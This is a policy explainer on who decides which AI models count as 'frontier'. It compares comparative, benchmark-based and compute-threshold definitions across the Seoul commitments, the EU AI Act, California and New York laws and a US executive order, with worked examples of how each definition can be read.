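# Who decides which AI models count as frontier

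## What follows from calling a model frontier

A company that considers its new AI model "frontier" will usually test it for severe risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and publish a report on the results. If the company decides that the model falls short of the frontier, it may do neither. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Much of what companies and governments have promised about AI safety since 2023 depends on this word, but *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) finds no agreed definition. Some writers compare a model's abilities with those of other models, some look for dangerous abilities, some measure the computation used in training, and a few dismiss the idea as hype.

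### Some basic terms

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, from answering questions to writing software. ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model that only composes music or only forecasts the weather is narrow, and most rules about frontier models don't cover it, however good it is.

Developers train a general-purpose model by running huge amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, and changing those numbers slightly until the network predicts the data well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, compares it to counting how many times the beads move on an abacus. Some laws set a cut-off at 10^26 FLOP, which is a one followed by 26 zeros.

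Compute measures how much computation was used to train a model. To find out what the model can do, people use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For instance, a benchmark might contain several hundred programming problems, each with a hidden test that the model's code must pass. Because every model gets the same tasks, people can use the scores to compare models, at least on those tasks.

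Safety frameworks and system cards come up constantly. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on severe risks. It sets out which dangers the developer tests for, which results would cause concern, and what the developer will do if it gets them. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a particular model, covering the model's abilities, its risks and the safety tests the developer ran.

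### Where the term came from

In July 2023, 24 researchers, some at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft and others at universities and think tanks, argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) that governments should regulate the most capable AI models. They quoted an earlier definition of "frontier AI" and worked out what the term might mean as a category for regulators. They applied it to highly capable foundation models (roughly, general-purpose models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that "could possess dangerous capabilities" severe enough to threaten public safety. Their examples included letting a non-expert design and make a new biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control through deception.

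Because of the word "could", that definition includes models that have not been shown to have dangerous abilities. In 2023 the authors thought that no model in use had yet shown such abilities, and they saw no reliable way to predict which future model would. They also wanted a rule that a developer could apply before there was a model to test. So they proposed stand-ins for dangerous abilities. Regulators might assume that any model that advances the state of the art could be dangerous, and might identify such models in advance by their very large training compute. They gave 10^26 FLOP as an example and estimated that this much computation would cost about $100 million or more.

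Early definitions of "frontier" were meant to identify dangerous models. They treated being ahead of other models as a sign of possible danger, and heavy compute as a sign of being ahead. Later rule-writers have tended to use only one of these three criteria, which probably explains much of the present disagreement over what "frontier" means.

Anderljung and colleagues wrote that their definition of frontier AI was not precise enough for regulators, that none of the more exact versions they considered seemed fully satisfying, and that it was not their role to decide what regulation should cover.

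Companies were already using their own definitions. On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Their joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), defines frontier models as large-scale models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". This definition no longer mentioned danger and instead compared models with existing ones. The Forum opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models by its own definition.

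Five days earlier, seven companies had made voluntary promises to the Biden administration. Ee and O'Brien noted at the time, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, that these too covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that this wording excluded GPT-4, then the best general-purpose system available, and any later model that only matched it.

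The British government chose a wider definition for the AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park that autumn. Its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. This again included the existing leaders, and the paper named the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard as examples.

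Some critics reject the term altogether. A 2026 article on the law and policy site Just Security called it "a bit of tech jargon with its own sketchy origin story". Ravindran and colleagues record a related complaint, that talk of the frontier draws attention from AI's existing harms to hypothetical ones. Even if that complaint is right, it still matters who applies the label, because obligations now depend on it.

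### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the broadest set of voluntary obligations, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi. Four more had joined by February 2025, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai.

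The policy archive AGORA holds a copy of the text, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The main promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Signatories also undertook to:

- assess the risks of a model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable, and explain how they chose them;
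- describe the safeguards that would keep risks below those thresholds, and in the extreme refrain from developing or deploying a model if no safeguard would do;
- assign responsibility and resources for all this inside the company;
- report publicly on how they carry it out, except where that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

The text applies only to frontier models and systems, which a note at the end defines. A model or system counts as frontier AI if it is general-purpose and highly capable, can handle many different tasks, and has abilities that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The signatories did not specify which models are the most advanced, on which tasks a new model has to match them, or who makes the comparison. They did require that it should be possible to assess whether a model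 has breached a risk threshold, but they set no such requirement for frontier status, even though a model has to be frontier before any threshold applies to it.

It is hard to tell from outside how much this matters in practice. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, counts twelve companies with published policies, all of them among the twenty signatories to the commitments. Some of the eight signatories without a policy may have missed the deadline. But a signatory that considers none of its models frontier could also argue that it has nothing to write a framework about, and the commitments give nobody the authority to contradict it.

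Mistral AI signed at Seoul but does not appear on METR's list. In May 2026, Sexton included Mistral Large 3 among the seven models he considered frontier. His only criterion was "state-of-the-art", so the list is one analyst's judgement and doesn't establish that Mistral did anything wrong. Mistral's own view of whether its models are frontier would be no easier to verify.

### What hangs on the label today

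Since Seoul, legislators and the White House have set duties or procedures for the most capable models. The table draws on Sexton's memo for the European and state laws, and on the text of the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| Source of the rule | What qualifies a model | What follows | Who applies the label |
|---|---|---|---|
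| Seoul commitments (voluntary) | Matching or exceeding the most advanced models | Risk assessment, a safety framework, public reporting | The developer |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Cybersecurity and reporting duties | The developer, from its own compute count; the European Commission can add models |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (the latter from January 2027) | 10^26 FLOP | Published risk assessments, incident reports, whistleblower protection | The developer, from its own compute count |
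| US executive order of June 2026 | Cyber ability above a threshold, on a classified test | Early government access for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) |

The same model can fall under some of these rules but not others. The European law calls the models in the table general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and its compute threshold is a tenth of the American states'. The executive order concerns only hacking ability. A very large model that is good at biology but not especially good at hacking could fall under the European and state laws but not the order, while a small model that hacks unusually well could fall under the order alone.

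In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which centres on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). If their contracts cover models a company chose not to treat as frontier, these auditors could become the first outsiders to see those models regularly.

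### Writing, applying and checking

The question of who decides whether a model is frontier can mean who writes the rule, who applies it to a given model, or who can check or overturn the result. The answers often differ within a single regime.

Whoever writes the rule chooses both the test and the kinds of things it applies to. The Seoul definition covers "models or systems", where a system may be a model together with the tools it can use. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has a wider scope that includes agents and robots built on frontier models, and predicts that the boundary will shift with the tools and permissions people give them. A compute threshold, by contrast, counts only the model's training.

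Anderljung and colleagues saw risks no matter who writes the definition. An expert regulator with a list of dangerous capabilities can keep the list current, but may also expand it over time until it burdens harmless work. Legislators can guard against that by specifying the factors a regulator must weigh, but this requires estimates that are very hard to make. And because most of the expertise is inside the companies, rules that rely on it may favor them.

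Even a precise public rule can leave private developers to apply it. California's legislature set a numerical threshold, but the developer holds the training records. A comparative rule gives developers more discretion, because the developer can choose the rival models and the benchmarks. Under the executive order, the NSA's director makes the determination, but the framework is voluntary, so a developer must first choose to submit its model.

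Few outsiders have both the evidence to check a result and the authority to overturn it. The European Commission has some of that authority, because it can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. The California and New York laws have no explicit equivalent. In the American federal scheme, the benchmarking is classified, and the administration finalised the accompanying framework in August 2026 without releasing it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, the public still did not know which models the framework covers, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

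Evidence is the easier of the two to supply. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes that companies disclose facts about a large training run before it begins, including its expected dates, compute and level of capability, and a description of the data. More compute and data generally yield a more capable model, so an outsider could check whether these figures are consistent. The outsider would then have some reason to trust consistent figures and could ask about any discrepancies. Belfield proposed the disclosures for risk assessment, but the same facts would help anyone test a claim that a model was never going to be frontier.

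Belfield argues that this would place little burden on companies, since they already hold all of the information. They are more likely to object that rivals could use it to infer release dates, performance and costs. Belfield proposes weighing that harm against the public benefit for each item, and giving the most sensitive details only to trusted parties, such as a company's home government. A government could then check whether a model counts as frontier even when the public could not.

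## Frontier as a comparison with other models

The Seoul commitments cover models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. A developer applying this wording to a particular model must make several choices.

"The most advanced models" could mean the best two or the best twenty. The phrase also has no date attached, so a developer could get different answers by making the comparison when it plans a model, when it releases the model, or a year later when rivals have overtaken it. The wording leaves open whether to count models that companies use internally but have not released. If a new model beats every rival at coding but trails them all in biology, the developer also has to decide whether the model must match the leaders in one area, in every area, or on average.

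The way people run the tests matters too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the software around the model and how much computation the model may use while answering. Researchers call the effort to draw out a model's abilities "elicitation". A developer that puts more of this effort into its rivals' models than into its own will make its own model look further behind than it is.

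### Definitions with a one-year window

The Frontier Model Forum now defines frontier models more exactly than it did when it started in 2023. According to its *Our mission*, a general-purpose model is frontier if it outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. The Forum deliberately made the definition broader than the current state of the art so that more companies could take part in its work.

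Suppose company A releases the best model in the world in January 2025, and company B releases a better one in June. For the next year, B's model is too new to be in the comparison set. When it enters in June 2026, A's model stops being frontier, even though it hasn't changed, because it can't outperform B's.

The Forum wrote this rule to decide which companies may join. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, applicants must supply evidence that they can develop or deploy frontier models, so they have an incentive to argue that their models qualify. A company that would face safety duties if its models qualified has an incentive to argue that they don't. Vague wording therefore does little harm in a membership rule but could do much more in a safety rule.

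In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use a similar window. They want independent auditors with access to confidential information to check AI companies' safety claims. These audits would cover general-purpose models and systems that are "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad set of general benchmarks. They see including systems as the main difference from the Forum's definition. So a model that falls short on its own could qualify once a developer combines it with good tools.

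The Forum accepts tests of high-risk capabilities as an alternative to ordinary benchmarks, while Brundage and colleagues use only general benchmarks. They acknowledge that a model trained on certain kinds of data could be dangerous in one area yet score poorly on those benchmarks, and they suggest that separate thresholds for particular risks could catch it.

They also acknowledge a problem with a fixed window. If progress slows, last year's best model is still nearly as good as this year's, so few models can match it and qualify. Many more qualify if progress speeds up, because last year's best is then far behind. The number of models under scrutiny would therefore change with the pace of progress, even if the number of dangerous models did not.

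### One set of scores, three definitions

These details matter a lot. For example, a developer might test a new model on three benchmarks and compare it with both the best model that has been widely deployed for over a year and the best model available today.

| | Coding | Science | Mathematics | Average | Average without coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 80 | 60 | 71 | 70.3 | 65.5 |
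| Best model deployed for over a year | 65 | 62 | 70 | 65.7 | 66.0 |
| Best current model | 78 | 75 | 82 | 78.3 | 78.5 |

If we assume for simplicity that the older model was still the state of the art exactly a year ago, it is the point of comparison for both the Forum's definition and the auditing paper's. The next table shows whether the new model is frontier under each definition, for four ways of reading the scores.

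| Definition | One benchmark is enough | Every benchmark | Average of all three | Average without coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Yes | No | No | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Under the Seoul wording, the new model qualifies only if a lead in coding is enough by itself. Under the other two definitions, its average is almost five points higher than the older model's, but half a point lower if the developer leaves out coding. The developer could give a respectable reason for leaving coding out, such as having built the model for research rather than programming.

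Getting the same result by changing the weights would be much harder. If science and mathematics count equally, the new model beats the older one once coding gets a little over 3% of the total weight. So the developer has to drop coding almost entirely, and an outsider who knew which benchmarks the developer had run would notice.

Elicitation could also change whether a model counts as frontier. Suppose the developer lets the new model think for longer and its science score rises from 60 to 63. It then beats the older model on every benchmark, so it is frontier under both one-year definitions, however anyone interprets the scores.

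"A year behind" can also mean that the best models had the new model's current scores a year ago. If the top scores rose steadily over the past year, the new model's average is about seven and a half months behind. It is 11 months behind in mathematics and about 14 in science, but it leads in coding. Brundage and colleagues ask for a broad set of benchmarks, which suggests that they mean an overall figure, but they don't specify how to calculate it.

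### Combining many benchmarks into one number

A plain average of test scores treats five points on an easy test as equal to five points on a hard one. It also works only if every model has taken the same tests, which is rare. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is meant to solve both problems. The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

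The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were tested on both. Ho and colleagues, who developed the approach, started with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links a model to a benchmark:

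expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. In Epoch's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty more sharply, but it is less useful for telling apart models far above or below it.

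A program fits C, D and α to all the scores at once, so nobody sets the difficulties by hand. Epoch then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The numbers are meaningful only when compared with each other.

The case for using one number is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically. Even between benchmarks from different fields, it was 0.68. These correlations are high enough to make a general index informative, but the choice of benchmarks can still change a model's rank.

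An index like this could make a one-year rule much more precise. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a regulator could draw the line 14 points below the leader. The regulator would still have to allow for error in the scores. Epoch puts the March 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, with a 90% interval from 142.6 to 147.3. That interval is as wide as four months of progress at that rate, and it overlaps with the intervals of OpenAI's lower-scoring o1 and higher-scoring o3.

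The closeness of the top models' scores is a good reason to prefer a time window to a rule that covers only the leader. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models of late 2025 within about 0.2 units of each other on their original scale, when the leading score was rising by 0.55 units a year. The gap between first and tenth was therefore less than five months, so a one-year window would include all ten. A rule that required a new model to exceed the best one would often depend on measurement error.

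### What an index leaves to judgement

Someone still has to choose the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their own set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The general index contains almost no tests of hacking ability, so Epoch AI built a separate cybersecurity index, adding 34 benchmarks. According to Epoch's *Domain-specific ECI*, some models have a cybersecurity score but no general score, including an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If a law defined frontier status by the general index, such a model would have no score, even though a regulator might care most about its hacking ability.

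How people divide up the tests also matters. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both gives it roughly double the weight, although the questions are the same.

A single number also hides differences between models with different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than its overall capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On a benchmark that involves images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes the same pattern as a second, much smaller factor behind the scores, and calls it only borderline significant. This probably matters little for most models. It matters more for highly specialised ones, which, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*,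 may get low general scores "despite being very capable within their domain".

Some of the scores come from developers, who may report only their best results. Epoch tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards that publish results whether good or bad. Google DeepMind funded the original paper, and two of its five authors worked there, though Epoch has full rights over the index.

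A model's score can also change without being retested, because Epoch calculates all the scores together and new results for other models affect them. Epoch also changed its statistical method in 2026 to estimate uncertainty better (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). These changes are sensible for research, but an update could move a model across a nearby legal threshold, so a rule based on the index would need to specify a version and a date.

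Developers disagree on which kind of measurement to use. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing developers by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed it as one candidate among several. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

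The two kinds of measurement can rank the same models in opposite order. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, gives figures for two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5 predicts text better, with a loss of about 0.876 against o3's 0.902 (lower is better), but it scores 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while o3 scores 149. If a frontier model had to be at least as good as o3, GPT-4.5 would qualify on loss but not on the index. Each company also calculates loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare trends across companies but not the figures themselves.

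The problem may get worse for the most capable models, where the label matters most. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report for METR that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

### Whether unreleased models count

Whether an unreleased model can be frontier and whether other models should be compared with it are separate questions that call for different answers.

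An unreleased model should be able to count as frontier. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model its developer never releases can still cause harm, for example if someone steals it or if it behaves in unintended ways while the company's staff are using it. They add that outside assessors usually can't see the AI systems a company uses internally. If frontier status began only at release, nobody would have to look at a model during the period when outsiders know least about it.

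Adding unreleased models to the comparison set also has a drawback, because it raises the standard that every other model must meet. Suppose one company has an internal model that scores 90 on all three benchmarks in the example above. The best model on the market, with 78, 75 and 82, would no longer match the most advanced model in existence. Under a strict reading of the Seoul wording, it would stop being frontier, even if millions of people were using it. The company could even cite its internal model to argue that its public model needs no special tests, and only that company could check the comparison.

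The Forum's wording deals with this fairly well. Any general-purpose model can be frontier, released or not, but it is compared only with widely deployed models, which outsiders can test for themselves. "Widely deployed" still needs a definition, since companies sometimes offer a model to a few selected customers for months before a general release.

The auditing paper does not specify whether the state of the art includes unreleased models, which can change whether a model counts as frontier. Suppose a rival finished a model with an average of 72 just over a year ago but released it only ten months ago. Under the Forum's definition, the rival's model is too recent to count, so the new model in the example is still frontier with its average of 70.3. But if the auditing paper's state of the art includes unreleased models, the new model is more than a year behind.

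### The "similarly safe or safer" comparison

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a comparison for a different purpose. Companies that sign the code are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. In return, they accept duties that include independent evaluation of their riskiest models, if they can find qualified evaluators. When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, many developers had signed, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

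The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must have good grounds to consider the reference model's risk acceptable and must know that model well, so it will often be one of the developer's own. The developer must also show that it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher than the reference model's, and the developer must know of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would increase the risk.

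Under this rule, high scores therefore count against a model, and the burden of proof is on the developer that wants the exemption. The new model in the example does not beat the older model on every benchmark, so it is not frontier under a strict version of the Forum's definition, and its developer would escape scrutiny. But it does beat the older model on two benchmarks. If those were the relevant tests, it would not count as similarly safe, and its developer would face scrutiny under this rule.

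Another advantage is that the reference model does not become more dangerous when a competitor releases something better. The weakness is that the developer makes the comparison and often knows more about both models than anyone who might check its work. Brundage and colleagues think similar criteria will eventually be necessary elsewhere, for instance to decide when an update to an AI product is large enough to make an earlier assessment out of date.

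### Does danger depend on rank?

Even a perfectly precise comparison might be the wrong thing to base safety duties on. The main argument against purely relative definitions goes like this:

1. The label "frontier" exists to pick out models that need special precautions because they could do severe harm.
2. Whether a model could do severe harm depends on what it can do.
3. When a rival releases a better model, the older model's rank falls but its abilities stay the same.
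4. So a model can lose its frontier status while remaining as dangerous as before.
5. A safety rule should not drop its precautions for a model that is as dangerous as before.

If this is right, a purely relative definition is a bad trigger for safety duties. A model that could guide a novice through making a known biological weapon would still be able to do so two years later, even if a dozen models were better at everything by then and it was nowhere near the frontier.

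How much harm a model adds depends partly on what people can already get elsewhere. If a dozen better models give the same help, one more may make little difference. Several companies reason this way in their safety frameworks, and the Frontier Model Forum calls it marginal risk assessment in a report on those frameworks. The alternative is to compare what people can do with each model to what they could do at a fixed date, such as 2023.

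The Forum's report also explains how marginal assessment can go wrong through "risk creep". Suppose a company takes precautions only when a model adds more than five points of risk to what is already available. If each new model adds four points, none of them triggers the rule, and after ten releases the total has risen by forty. Marginal assessment also works only if the better models would give the same help. Often they won't, because their developers have added safeguards, and a would-be attacker will then choose a weaker model without them.

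A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. The Forum notes that it doesn't account for changes in the outside world, and that a company that sticks to it could fall behind less careful rivals. This may be a reason to revise the baseline from time to time, but it is a weak reason to let it move automatically with every release.

A better defence of relative definitions is that unfamiliar risks are likely to appear first in the most advanced models, because people have had the least time to study them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* suggests that lawmakers care about frontier models partly because nobody can reliably predict what they will be able to do. A list of known dangers can't cover a danger that nobody has thought of yet, but a rule that covers the newest and most capable models at least makes someone examine them for such dangers.

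The paper compares this with American chemicals law. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals manufactured in the United States, and any substance not on the list is legally new and needs clearance, whether or not anyone suspects it is harmful. An AI law could likewise treat a model as frontier until regulators understood its abilities and risks well enough. According to the paper, this would be hard to put into practice because a regulator would need either a stand-in for "unknown" or a way to decide case by case.

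This defence works, but it supports less than a purely relative definition. It gives a reason to examine the leading models closely, but not to stop taking precautions with a model once an examination has found something dangerous. It also implies that a model should leave the frontier because somebody has studied it, whereas under the Forum's rule a model leaves because a better one has been on the market for a year. People learn a lot about a popular model from a year of wide use, but they may learn very little in that time about one that hardly anyone has tested.

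The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) makes a more practical case for a moving line. The think tank argues that a fixed line covers more models every year, including many that pose no catastrophic risk, so rules meant for a few exceptional systems burden ordinary ones. It notes that the EU's AI Act already defines "high-impact capabilities" by reference to the most advanced models, which also gives developers a way to argue that a model falls short. But it proposes a regularly updated definition based on the capabilities relevant to the risks, which is closer to an absolute standard than the title suggests.

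California's legislature once considered a mixture of the two. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047, an AI safety bill, covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much computation "in 2024". Because the date was fixed, later progress could not push a model out of the category. But developers in 2024 would have had to guess how such a model would perform, since the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP, according to the Center for Data Innovation, was Grok 3, released in February 2025. The legislature dropped the comparison from the final version, and the governor vetoed the bill.

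The idea could still work with a standard that people can test. A rule could name particular released models, benchmarks and test conditions, and cover every later model that does at least as well. Regulators could add a one-year window to cover the newest models before anyone knows what they can do. A model would count as frontier if it met either condition, and a rival's progress could stop it from meeting only the second.

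## Frontier as an amount of training compute

Under a compute threshold, the developer checks a model's total training compute against a number in the law. This avoids the complication of choosing which rival models, benchmarks and date to use in a comparison, and a competitor's next release can't change the result.

A developer can also estimate a model's training compute before training starts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, points out that developers may do this simply to set a budget. A developer can't have test results until it has a model, or count users until it has released one. By then it is too late to ask the developer to handle its training data differently. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the number of users and the money spent on a model are even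 less correlated with performance than compute is.

### How to estimate the total

For most language models, anyone who knows two numbers can estimate the training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network. Tokens are the pieces of text it trains on, often a word or part of a word. To process one token, the network performs two operations with each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per parameter. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

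Here are three invented models. The smallest is distilled from the largest, meaning that it learned by imitating the larger model's outputs.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | EU line, 10^25 | California line, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Largest | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Above | Above |
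| Distilled | 30 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 | Below | Below |

For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only those active parameters. If the largest model used only 50 billion of its trillion parameters per token, its training compute would be 6 × 10^24, below both thresholds.

### Four laws, two numbers

According to the copy of California's SB 53 on the legal site Counsel Stack, a foundation model is frontier if its training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model for which it has used, or intends to use, that much compute, so the law can apply before the training run passes that threshold.

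The strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A small AI lab inside a huge corporation therefore counts as large, while an independent start-up with several billion dollars from investors and almost no sales does not, even if the two train identical models. Legislators raised the revenue figure and dropped a requirement for independent audits in response to opposition to the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

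New York's RAISE Act originally used a similar compute threshold, but a model also had to have cost at least $100 million in compute, and the act covered distilled models. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's language, the Center for Data Innovation reports. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) welcomed the harmonisation because the two largest state efforts no longer place conflicting demands on developers.

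The amendments widened the New York law by removing the cost floor, which would have exempted a growing number of models above 10^26 FLOP as chips became cheaper. Anderljung and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 10^26 FLOP cost about as much as the floor, so the two conditions would have selected much the same models at that time. The amendments also narrowed the law. The distilled model in the table might have been covered under the original text, but its size alone excludes it under the new one.

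Illinois's SB 315 and the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, use the same threshold, though SB 315 adds outside audits. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold of 10^25 poses systemic risk, but the developer can contest this. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that disagreements over definitions and scope may look small but have often held up legislation.

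Nobody has shown that the risk of a catastrophe jumps at either threshold. SB 53, which is meant to prevent catastrophes, defines them as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for the American threshold, which it traces to President Biden's 2023 executive order. No model on the market had reached 10^26 when the order adopted it.

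### What goes into the total

The formula covers only the main training run. Developers also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and put it through reinforcement learning. California counts the compute used for both, and for any other "material modifications" the developer makes to an earlier model.

The EU's AI Act counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, which is text that one model writes so that another can train on it. SB 53's definition doesn't mention synthetic data. Generating this text can take more computation than training on it. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so if the largest model wrote all 15 trillion tokens for the distilled one, that would take 3 × 10^25 FLOP, about eleven times as much as training the distilled model. The distilled model's total would rise from 2.7 × 10^24 to about 3.3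 × 10^25, well above the EU line. It would cross that line even if the larger model wrote only a quarter of the text.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for counting all the compute a developer uses on a project, because any narrower rule would give developers a reason to move work into exempt categories. That seems right for synthetic data, which can account for most of the compute used to make a small model. But a broader count also requires more record-keeping and more judgement about where one project ends and another begins. If a developer uses one large set of synthetic data for five models, for example, it could count all the compute used to generate that data toward each model, or only a fifth.

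Whether a small model counts as frontier can also depend on how it was made. A developer could prune the largest model, cutting out most of its parameters and then training what remains. On a plain reading of SB 53, this modifies an existing model, so the original 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP still counts and the small model is frontier. If the developer instead trains a new network of the same size on the large model's outputs, the count starts from zero, even though the two small models could be equally capable.

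Lawmakers also have to decide what happens when one company improves another's model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the second company also counts as a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the mid-sized model in the table, that means more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so most businesses that adapt a model don't take on its developer's duties.

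California has no such fraction, and its wording may allow a frontier model to exist without a frontier developer. Suppose company A trains an open model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and company B uses another 4 × 10^25 to improve it. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. But the statute defines a frontier developer by the compute the company itself has used or intends to use, and neither company has used 10^26. Under the European rule, company B would clearly be responsible, because it used more than half as much compute as company A.

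### Who can move the line

The European Commission can itself change the EU threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The AI Act lists improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to change it, but has no formula for automatic adjustment.

In California, only the legislature can change the compute threshold. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have had a state agency update its definition of a covered model by yearly regulation, according to LegiPlex's summary. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.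 *Legal Considerations* describes a compromise in which the statute sets a basic definition and an agency keeps a more detailed one up to date.

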